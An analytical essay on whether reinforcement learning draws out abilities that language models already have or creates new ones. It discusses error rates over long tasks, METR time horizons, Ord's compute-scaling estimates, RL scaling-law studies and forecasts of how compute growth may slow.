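The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of success and that any error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments contradict the first. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model looked up a word and added its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

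To find out why, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the models made at turn 100, even models with more than 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models aim for success instead of continuing the pattern in the record. It may also help that these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason first, so some of the benefit may come from how developers manage the record.

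The best data on realistic tasks come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fits METR's results roughly as well as the curve METR used. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimates that 80% horizons are between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons, so success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate predicts.

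Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12, where a constant failure rate would give about 6%. Better recovery from mistakes could explain this, but Ord points out that differences in skill among the people tested could too.

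Differences among tasks cause a similar problem. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a curve of success against length cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are better evidence. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. One possible explanation is that some tasks contain a particular step the agent can't do, since random slips would not produce this pattern. The pattern could also arise because some tasks are harder throughout than others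 of the same length, or because runs launched together share technical faults.

Error correction can lengthen tasks a great deal. Suppose a model gets a step right with probability p, notices a failed attempt with probability d, and tries again whenever it notices. Its eventual chance of getting the step right is

p / (1 − d(1 − p))

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.9, this is about 99.5%, which raises the length of task an agent completes half the time from 13 steps to about 130. A base model may already notice mistakes, but unreliably, in which case reinforcement learning could elicit this ability. METR's researchers read transcripts of agents' runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. The agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback, where d would be low.

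Voting is another form of correction. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A single model with 99.9% accuracy per move would have essentially no chance of finishing without an error. The system did so by sampling at least three answers for every move and choosing among them by vote. A few moves needed more than five rounds of voting, but the samples' errors differed enough for the right answer to win. Voting gave only marginal gains in preliminary tests by Sinha and colleagues. The puzzle is an unusually favourable case, because it consists of a million similar moves that the model could already usually get right.

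### A step the base model almost never gets right

All these methods need each step to succeed reasonably often before training. In a variant of Kwa's example, the base model does 19 of the steps perfectly and gets the remaining one right once in a million attempts. Its chance of completing the whole task is about one in a million, the same as when every step was a coin flip. But if training never samples a success on the remaining step, it has nothing to reinforce, and the task stays out of reach.

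Error correction does little for a step that a model gets right once in a million attempts. If the model notices 90% of its failures and retries whenever it does, its chance of success rises to only one in 100,000. With a perfect checker, it would eventually succeed, but only after a million attempts on average. Voting lowers the chance of success, because the right answer would win a majority among three samples only about three times in a trillion.

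Suppose instead that the hardest step succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each of the other 19 succeeds half the time. The base model then completes the task about once in 500 million attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises the other steps to 99%, the model completes the task about once in 1,200 attempts, and reinforcement learning can start to improve the hard step. Making ordinary steps reliable can therefore bring some rare steps within range of training. A step that succeeds once in a million attempts would remain out of range for most training budgets unless a teacher model or a person supplied it.

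What counts as a single step also depends on how finely the task is divided. A step that succeeds once in a million attempts may be a chain of 20 smaller steps that each succeed half the time, and a developer could train those separately. The pretraining limit is serious only if a task contains a step that the model rarely gets right, that has no easier parts, and that has no alternative route. Sampling whole tasks cannot show whether such a step exists, since both versions of Kwa's example have the same success rate. An experimenter could instead give the base model part of a correct solution and sample the next step a few thousand times. This would take far less computation than millions of full attempts, though someone would have to supply the partial solutions and judge the results. The test would be most useful for research tasks, including those in AI alignment, where a project may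 depend on one unusual idea.

### What the higher limit would amount to

One commenter on Kwa's post said the 20-step example was enough to keep the study from changing their mind at all. Another objected that many people expect much more from reinforcement learning than a substantial improvement, because they think it will start a loop in which AI systems improve their own successors. This commenter argued that if training only makes a model reliable at steps it can already sometimes do, progress on long tasks would still soon reach a ceiling. That ceiling might be exponentially higher than the one on single steps and still not be very impressive.

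The arithmetic partly supports this. Raising the model's reliability on each step from 50% to 99% makes success on the 20-step task about 860,000 times more likely, but the length of task it completes half the time grows only from one step to 69. If reliability stopped improving there, the gain would be useful but limited. As the error rate approaches zero, however, the feasible length grows without bound, though the model is still limited in the kinds of steps it can take. How impressive that would be depends on how much valuable work consists of long sequences of familiar steps. A large software project might contain many such sequences, but a new scientific theory might need at least one step of another kind.

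The same commenter also distinguished what a network can output from what its learned algorithm can compute, which the "2 + 2 = duck" example illustrates. Suppose somebody from the year 3000 sent us a solution to the P versus NP problem, a famous open question in computer science. We could force today's model to output it word for word, but in the commenter's view the activity inside the network would be essentially random and not reasoning towards the solution. As the number of samples grows, successes would at first come from unlikely but genuine reasoning, and at some point they would start to come only from breakdowns of the algorithm.

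If reinforcement learning cannot go beyond that algorithm, some steps might stay out of reach however long training continues. But a whole answer can be very improbable even when the algorithm is working normally. Kwa's chain of 20 steps succeeds once in a million attempts, although the model computes every step in its normal way. A chain of 100 such steps would succeed less than once in 10^30 attempts. No single number of samples can therefore mark the point beyond which every success is an accident, because that number would depend on the length of the task.

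The forum user Jozdien replied that reinforced changes can compound and take the model away from its original algorithm, but agreed that if training only ever elicited what the learned algorithm could already do, abilities would level off at something unremarkable by the standards of superintelligence. Making a model do reliably what it could previously do only with an extremely large number of attempts is a much bigger change, though, and does not imply the same ceiling.

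Jozdien asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a short script that transposes a matrix, and measured how well GPT-4's base model predicted the answer. The base model gave o4-mini's tokens a typical probability of about 41%, compared with 15% for the tokens of the base model's own answer. Jozdien argued that o4-mini is clearly a much better model, even though its answer looks like something the base model could write. The test used a single prompt, and predictability is a rough guide to what the base model could write. Another commenter noted that a model that often repeats parts of the question will seem predictable even if its important reasoning is not.

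Compounding has a clear mechanism in the case of the one-in-1,000 step, where progress on ordinary steps gives training its first successes on a harder one. But it needs some rewarded samples at every stage. The curriculum experiments suggest that these can run out quickly, since two of three models mostly stopped improving after the first round. Neither commenter had evidence from inside a network about whether long training builds new procedures.

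### Time horizons with eight attempts

Kwa also tried to estimate how much of AI agents' progress came from reliability alone. If reinforcement learning had mainly made models reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do, time horizons should have grown more slowly when a model gets eight attempts at each task than when it gets one. He recalculated METR's horizons using pass@8 for two models that are now long out of date, GPT-4 and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1:

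| | GPT-4 | o1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 horizon | 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 7.8 times |
| pass@8 horizon | 24 minutes | 151 minutes | 6.3 times |

The horizon grew slightly more slowly with eight attempts, but Kwa thought the difference could be noise. He estimated that if reinforcement learning had caused all the growth since 2023, the improvement at pass@8 would have been barely half that at pass@1. He listed several possible explanations, including that o1 had a better base model, that reinforcement learning helps larger models more, and that METR's tasks show the same effect as his 20-step example. He called the calculation "quick and dirty". It used the models that led at pass@1 but should have used those that led at pass@8, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model, did worse than o1 with eight attempts.

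The 20-step effect alone could account for most of the result. If steps are independent and equally reliable, a model's pass@8 horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts) is about 3.6 times its pass@1 horizon (the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in one attempt). This ratio doesn't depend on how reliable the steps are, so training that only made steps more reliable would multiply both horizons by the same factor. In Kwa's figures, the ratio is 4.8 for GPT-4 and 3.9 for o1, not far from the predicted 3.6. The match may be partly luck, since METR's repeated runs have the same outcome more often than independent runs would.

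Kwa's test therefore counts against the idea that o1 only became reliable at whole tasks that GPT-4 could already complete within eight attempts. It does not show that o1 could take even one step that GPT-4 could not. A better test would compare a base model step by step with its own reinforcement-trained version on the same long tasks, to rule out differences in pretraining.

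## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

A model that performs each step more reliably can complete longer tasks, but training for that reliability takes compute, most of which is used to generate the model's attempts. In October 2025, Toby Ord, who had earlier proposed the half-life model of agents' failures, argued that this compute improves models surprisingly little. By his estimate, using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it use 100 times as much inference compute. He thought the gains so far had been practical only because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning compute.

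A shallow slope has several possible causes, most of them unrelated to the base model. So even if Ord is right, it doesn't follow that reinforcement learning is running out of abilities to elicit.

### Two slopes on OpenAI's charts

Ord began with a chart from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that plots accuracy on AIME against reinforcement learning compute in one panel and inference compute in the other. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both are logarithmic and seem to cover about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning compute raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. That is 30 percentage points per tenfold increase for inference and about 16.5 for reinforcement learning.

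At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord treated the slope as exactly half the inference slope, which gives 10,000. This rounding matters little compared with the other uncertainties. OpenAI's later chart for o3, the successor to o1, covers a wider range and shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times as much.

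If the slope is half as steep, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by some factor improves performance as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of that factor, so ten times as much reinforcement learning is equivalent to about three times as much inference. Ord checked this by comparing finished models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. On two benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. Ord had no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning compute, so the second comparison fits his rule only if OpenAI increased it tenfold again.

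Better pretraining could explain some of the gains in these comparisons. But according to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If that unconfirmed claim is right, the gains came from later training, though they would reflect better algorithms and training problems as well as more compute.

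Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, cautions against drawing strong conclusions from a few points on charts with no numbers on their axes. All the training curves come from OpenAI. Ord inferred that other developers' training scales no better, because their models were about as good. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost of training, and that later algorithms have probably improved the slope.

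A different objection, from one reader, is that performance eventually levels off as inference compute grows, and more reinforcement learning may raise the level at which this happens. The reader asked whether anyone would expect the purely pretrained version of xAI's Grok 4 to match the finished model with 100 times as much inference compute. If not, an exchange rate measured where both curves are still rising leaves out the main reason to do reinforcement learning.

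Ord largely agreed, and said that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from helping models use longer reasoning well. In the first step from a base model to a reasoning model, training somewhat improved answers at a fixed reasoning length, but it helped more by making it worthwhile to reason for about 30 times as long. Epoch AI accepts this account, and says that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference, including many of METR's. Performance could plateau at a higher level even if reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the base model already has, because more reliable steps make longer reasoning worthwhile.

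Developers pay for training once but for inference every time somebody uses the model. Ord therefore expected further progress to make models more expensive to use. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models behind this trend.

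### What a tenfold increase costs

Whether a poor exchange rate matters depends on how much of the training compute already goes to reinforcement learning. If a developer uses r times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total from 1 + r to 1 + 10r times the pretraining compute.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after a tenfold increase | Growth in total |
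|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord used the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. Adding 9% to the training bill is an excellent bargain if it saves users from paying for three times as many tokens. By the third row, the same improvement multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that row. Ord estimated that the industry had by then raised reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about half a million.

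The table counts arithmetic operations and probably understates the cost in money. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, because generating attempts uses hardware less efficiently. At the middle of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning costs twice as much as one in pretraining. If a developer that uses equal numbers of operations for both stages then did ten times as much reinforcement learning, its total bill would grow sevenfold, not 5.5-fold.

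Ord estimates that a developer would need 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to get an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. His calculation starts with the roughly 100-fold increase in pretraining compute between GPT generations up to GPT-4. Two earlier estimates, one of them by Epoch AI, suggest that matching 100 times as much training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same improvement, so it needs six, which is 1,000,000 times as much compute.

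Small errors in these estimates change the result a lot, because each estimate feeds into an exponent. If reinforcement learning needs 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in compute as inference, instead of twice as many, the compute multiplier for a GPT-sized improvement falls from 1,000,000 to about 32,000. If instead 100 times as much inference is enough to match a GPT generation, it falls to 10,000. One commenter agreed that reinforcement learning scales worse than pretraining, but guessed that it needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases, rather than the three times implied by Ord's estimates. A GPT-sized improvement would then take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

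Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, even the lowest of these figures would multiply the total bill by about 500. So even if Ord's estimate is far off, his conclusion holds that developers cannot soon get another GPT-sized improvement by spending more on reinforcement learning alone, provided that algorithms stay as they are.

### Why the slope might be shallow

Ord connected the poor scaling to how little a model learns from a pass/fail grade. He estimated that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction does. A commenter pointed out that a constant disadvantage cannot explain a shallower slope. If performance grows with the logarithm of compute C, and reinforcement learning wastes all but one part in k, then

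a + b log(C/k) = (a − b log k) + b log C

The waste lowers the whole line, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds the same amount. The slope would be shallower only if efficiency fell as training continued.

Longer answers could have that effect. During DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the average answer grew roughly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a developer who uses 100 times as much compute gets ten times as many steps. If ability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope of ability against the logarithm of compute. Ord accepted that this could explain part of the gap. By his estimates, reinforcement learning needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, and lengthening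 answers would account for a factor of two, leaving a factor of 1.5 unexplained.

Some of the rest may come from a shortage of good training problems. While reinforcement learning cost little, developers could add compute more easily than they could write new problems, so models would have learned less and less from problems they had already seen. The same commenter expected the slope to improve as developers spend more on problems. Controlling answer length could also help. Both remedies would work whether training elicits abilities or creates them.

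### A scaling law with a ceiling

Ord expected the straight lines on OpenAI's charts to be the middle parts of S-shaped curves. The largest public study of such curves is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on written reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of these and regularly measured the average pass rate over 16 attempts at each. After C GPU-hours, the pass rate R followed

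R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

The team's fitted values show how the three parameters interact. With batches of 768 answers, they found A = 0.61, C_mid = 2,542 and B = 1.92. With a batch size of 2,048, they found A = 0.645, C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70. If both runs start at a pass rate of 30%, a number chosen only for illustration, the law gives:

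| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 47.9% | 33.5% |
| 10,000 | 58.9% | 46.0% |
| 30,000 | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |
| 300,000 | 61.0% | 64.4% |

The smaller batch looks much better at 10,000 GPU-hours but is worse at 100,000. A forecaster who drew a straight line through its first two data points on a logarithmic axis would predict about 80% at 100,000 GPU-hours, which is 19 percentage points too high. Forecasters could make the same mistake with OpenAI's charts, because nobody outside the company knows how close the curves were to flattening.

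To test the law, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. This test was easier than it sounds because, according to the fitted values, the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway point, and the second half added only about 5%. The choice of formula also affects the estimated ceiling. The team also fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the part of the run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. It predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the actual curve levelled off near 65%.

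The ceiling also depended on how the developers trained the model. These changes had the clearest effects:

| Change | Fitted asymptote |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's output layer | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Output limit raised from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.61 to 0.645 |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 0.61 to 0.645 |
| 8-billion-parameter model replaced by the much larger Llama-4 Scout | 0.61 to 0.71 |

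The choice of training objective also affected the ceiling, with CISPO reaching a higher one than DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. Other choices mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how to average the loss, how to normalise rewards, and whether to continue training while the model was still writing new attempts. The fitted ceilings of repeated runs differed by up to about 0.02, so smaller differences mean little.

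Whether a design choice affects the ceiling or the speed can depend on the rest of the recipe, though. The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time. Most reversals barely changed the ceiling, even when the team removed the arithmetic fix that had added nine points to an earlier recipe. In slides from a conference talk, Khatri and colleagues warn that longer training cannot make up for a recipe's low ceiling. Epoch AI cites the same study against Ord because ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, though the study used much less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3.

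The arithmetic fix raised the asymptote above 0.52 on the same pretrained model, so 0.52 cannot have been the limit set by pretraining. When a curve flattens, the developer has found the limit of one combination of model, training problems and method.

### What each view predicts about the ceiling

If reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, the trained model's average pass rate cannot exceed the base model's pass@k, with k as large as is practical. Suppose the model in the worked example, which starts with a pass rate of 30%, solves 75% of the held-out problems at least once in 1,000 attempts. Elicitation alone could then raise the asymptote as high as 0.75. Both fitted asymptotes are well below that, so the developers could raise them considerably without creating new abilities. An asymptote of 0.85 would be evidence that training had created new abilities,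 at least by the standard of 1,000 attempts.

If reinforcement learning creates abilities, the base model's large-k score does not limit what training can reach. Developers could keep improving the model by giving it harder problems as it progresses, because its new skills would let it learn from problems that were previously too hard. Khatri and colleagues kept both the model and the training problems fixed, so their law describes the conditions in which this is least likely to happen. They also fitted the law to average pass rates. Without the starting model's large-k score on the same problems, those rates cannot show whether reinforcement learning created new abilities or was limited by pretraining.

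Choosing k is hard because the practical number of attempts grows with the training budget. At 16 attempts per problem on each pass through the data, ten passes give 160 attempts. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts then has a 1.6% chance of being solved at least once. With ten times as many attempts, the chance is about 15%. If problems are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of difficulty, each tenfold increase in compute puts roughly the same number of new problems within reach. Elicitation alone could then produce the steady logarithmic gains on OpenAI's charts.

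Developers may do best to make more attempts at each problem as their compute budgets grow. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how to divide sampling compute, found that the best number of attempts per problem generally rises with total sampling compute. The pattern was noisier on hard problems because at some budgets it was better to try more problems instead.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, and found that the base model did help to predict the ceiling. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, trained them on written lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every correct move. The better a model predicted held-out human games after pretraining, the better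 it solved puzzles after reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more pretraining data also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Both patterns appeared again with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

Most of the runs ended too early to show a ceiling. Only the runs with 20-million-parameter models were long enough for Shen and colleagues to fit one reliably, and there, too, better pretraining predicted a higher ceiling. We would expect this if reinforcement learning only elicits what the base model could already do. But we would often see the same result if it creates new abilities, because a model with better basic skills has more to build on.

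In the chess models, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models. On hard puzzles, training sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices. Shen and colleagues describe these moves as nearly absent before training and conclude that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen. But many of these discoveries could be elicitation, as with the questions that the *KARL* agent newly solved, because a model with a success rate just under 5% often succeeds within 16 attempts. Training also made the model more confident in wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat.

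Companies have tested much larger amounts of reinforcement learning, but they publish less about it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its coding model Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the previous version, starting from the same pretrained model (*Introducing Composer 1.5*, 2026). Post-training used more compute than the pretrained model's developer had used for pretraining, and Cursor reports that scores on its internal benchmark kept rising. For the next model, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows both the average score and the best score among K attempts rising during training. Cursor concludes that its training did more than reweight solutions the model could already find.

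These are Cursor's claims about its own product, based on tests that outsiders cannot repeat. They still count against the idea that reinforcement learning stops helping once it uses as much compute as pretraining. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because Cursor trains on long coding tasks, where a model can improve its best result from several attempts just by performing each step more reliably.

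### Poor returns without a base model

Reinforcement learning can have poor returns even when it creates every ability a system has. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. The agents had no pretraining, so they had no existing abilities to elicit. The team gave each agent an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, by comparing its results with other agents' on the same game levels.

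Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times the compute would do better than its predecessor on about four levels in five. The gain stayed roughly constant, so each further gain of the same size took ten times as much compute as the last. A logarithmic curve therefore does not show that a model has only been using up abilities from pretraining.

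Zheng and colleagues also found that the choice of score affects whether progress looks smooth. They could extrapolate Elo to runs with up to 100 times as much compute, but not the average game score. Elo has no maximum, but a pass rate on a fixed set of problems must eventually flatten because it cannot exceed 100%. Part of the flattening in language models' accuracy may come from this limit. The comparison is imperfect because the games are far simpler than mathematics or programming and give many small rewards. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every reinforcement learning environment has a scaling law.

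Good returns are equally ambiguous. At its midpoint, the small-batch curve in the worked example rises by about 34 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, and elicitation could account for the whole rise. Du and colleagues' model improved on problems that its base version already solved about one time in four, and that sort of improvement comes quickly and with little compute. A more informative experiment would train several base models with the same recipe until their curves flattened, then compare each asymptote with the base model's score on the same problems after thousands of attempts. The experimenters would also have to check individual problems, since a trained model could score lower overall than its base model while solving some problems that the base model never does.

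### Dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Poor returns do not mean that developers should spend little on reinforcement learning. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining adds a points to a model's performance, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds b points. For any fixed total, the best share for reinforcement learning is then

b / (a + b)

Ord's chain of estimates makes a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute worth a third as much as one in pretraining compute, so b = a/3. Even this pessimistic estimate puts the best share of training compute for reinforcement learning at 25%, and the commenter's more optimistic guess puts it between 33% and 40%. These figures depend on the assumption that the two stages' contributions add up. On Ord's estimate, a developer below 25% can still make gains with relatively little compute by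 increasing reinforcement learning alone, while one already at 25% has to increase both stages together.

Shen and colleagues used their chess results to estimate the best division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning for models they had not trained. The estimated share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. The closeness of these estimates to 25% is probably a coincidence. The share may have risen because more pretraining data made each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute more valuable, which amounts to raising b in the simple formula.

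*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about large budgets. In this theoretical model, a developer divides compute among pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls as the total budget grows. Models trained with only pretraining and reinforcement learning reach a plateau, which fine-tuning can overcome. Shen and colleagues kept the amount of fine-tuning fixed, so they could not have detected a shift of compute towards it.

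The theoretical plateau resembles the experiments in which reinforcement learning alone stalled but solutions from a stronger model helped. However, the advantage of fine-tuning on such solutions shrinks as they contain more errors, and developers cannot get correct solutions to problems that nobody has solved.

The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning varies widely. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, says that pretraining took most of the GPU-hours, while all of post-training took about nine days. Cursor says that 85% of the compute in its later model Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't separate the two.

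Some of this variation comes from what developers want their models to do. Another commenter on Ord's argument imagined a developer that would do best to spend 5% on reinforcement learning if it counted only abilities that pretraining can also teach. The developer might still spend 70%, because some valuable skills, such as working with particular software tools, are almost impossible to learn from existing text. The split also depends on what developers have to pay for. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an openly released model, so another company had already paid for the pretraining.

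## Capability forecasts under each answer

If reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, a developer that has made a model reliable at everything its base model can sometimes do needs a better base model to go further. A forecast that assumes this therefore depends heavily on how fast pretraining improves. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that progress might slow sharply around 2029 and stay slow for decades if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by then and reinforcement learning cannot take over from pretraining.

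### Nesov's slowdown

Nesov begins with the largest systems that developers use, or will soon use, for pretraining:

| Year | Chips | Cost of the system | Operations in a pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | no estimate | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 (projection) | no estimate | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |

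Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of these systems grows about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, improves about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest of the growth. If spending kept rising at the same pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks is probably out of reach unless AI has become far more useful by then.

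Once spending stops rising, the fastest systems can improve only through better price-performance. They would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but if price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years.

Text would run short at around the same time. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This gets more out of a given amount of compute but requires more text. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model should train on about 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 in a well-known older estimate for ordinary models. A 2026 run would then need 400 trillion tokens and a 2028 run 1,400 trillion. The developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout used 36 and 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, so a dataset of that size would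 cover about half of the 2026 run's needs but only a small part of the 2028 run's.

So far, the forecast concerns money, chips and text, and would be the same whatever reinforcement learning does. Nesov then asks whether reinforcement learning could keep progress going after pretraining slows. If reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities the base model already has, the base model limits what it can reach, and slower pretraining means slower progress overall.

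Nesov gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously. First, s1 brought models to about the level of RLVR-trained ones by fine-tuning them on only 1,000 written chains of reasoning, which would be surprising if the models had lacked most of the ability beforehand. Second, he draws a stricter limit from the study by Yue and colleagues than they did. In their experiments, the base model overtook the trained one at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark, and the crossing point hardly moved with other algorithms or longer training. Suppose the crossing is at 32 attempts, where both models solve half the problems. If further training never moves it to a larger number of attempts, the trained model's pass@1 can never exceed 50%, because its pass@1 cannot be higher than its pass@32, which would be no higher than the base model's 50%.

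Runs of at most 450 steps on 2,000 problems are limited evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues later raised pass@128 by training on problems at the edge of a model's competence, so a crossing that doesn't move in one short run may move in a longer run with better problems.

Creation would remove the limit on what reinforcement learning can reach, but developers would still be short of compute. Suppose ability grows with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. If compute growth slowed from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, the number of tenfold increases a year would fall from 0.55 to 0.15, and progress from this source would fall to about a quarter of its earlier pace. Creation might matter more through its effect on funding. Models that kept gaining new abilities would be more likely to earn the revenue to justify a $770 billion system, so spending might keep rising.

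### Margins, lags and better algorithms

In the comments, Nesov said he could not confidently rule out the slowdown, but he did not present it as his main expectation. He also allowed that, with more compute, reinforcement learning might start creating abilities, as it did in AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. He expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

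Readers disputed the 22-year figure. One pointed out that the price of a training system includes Nvidia's large profit margin, which would shrink if demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that cutting the whole cost by 60% would be a one-off gain worth 2.8 years. Another reader estimated the supply of chips directly and got growth of about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov came close to this figure when he assumed that by 2050 the largest AI companies would each invest about three times as much a year as the largest projects of 2027–2029 had cost. On that assumption, the second 2,000-fold increase would end in about 2045 instead of 2050. However, he expected investment to fall in the early 2030s and then rise faster from a lower level, rather than grow steadily. A further objection is that chip sales pay for the research that improves chips, so price-performance might stall once spending levels off,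 in which case the increase could take even longer than 22 years.

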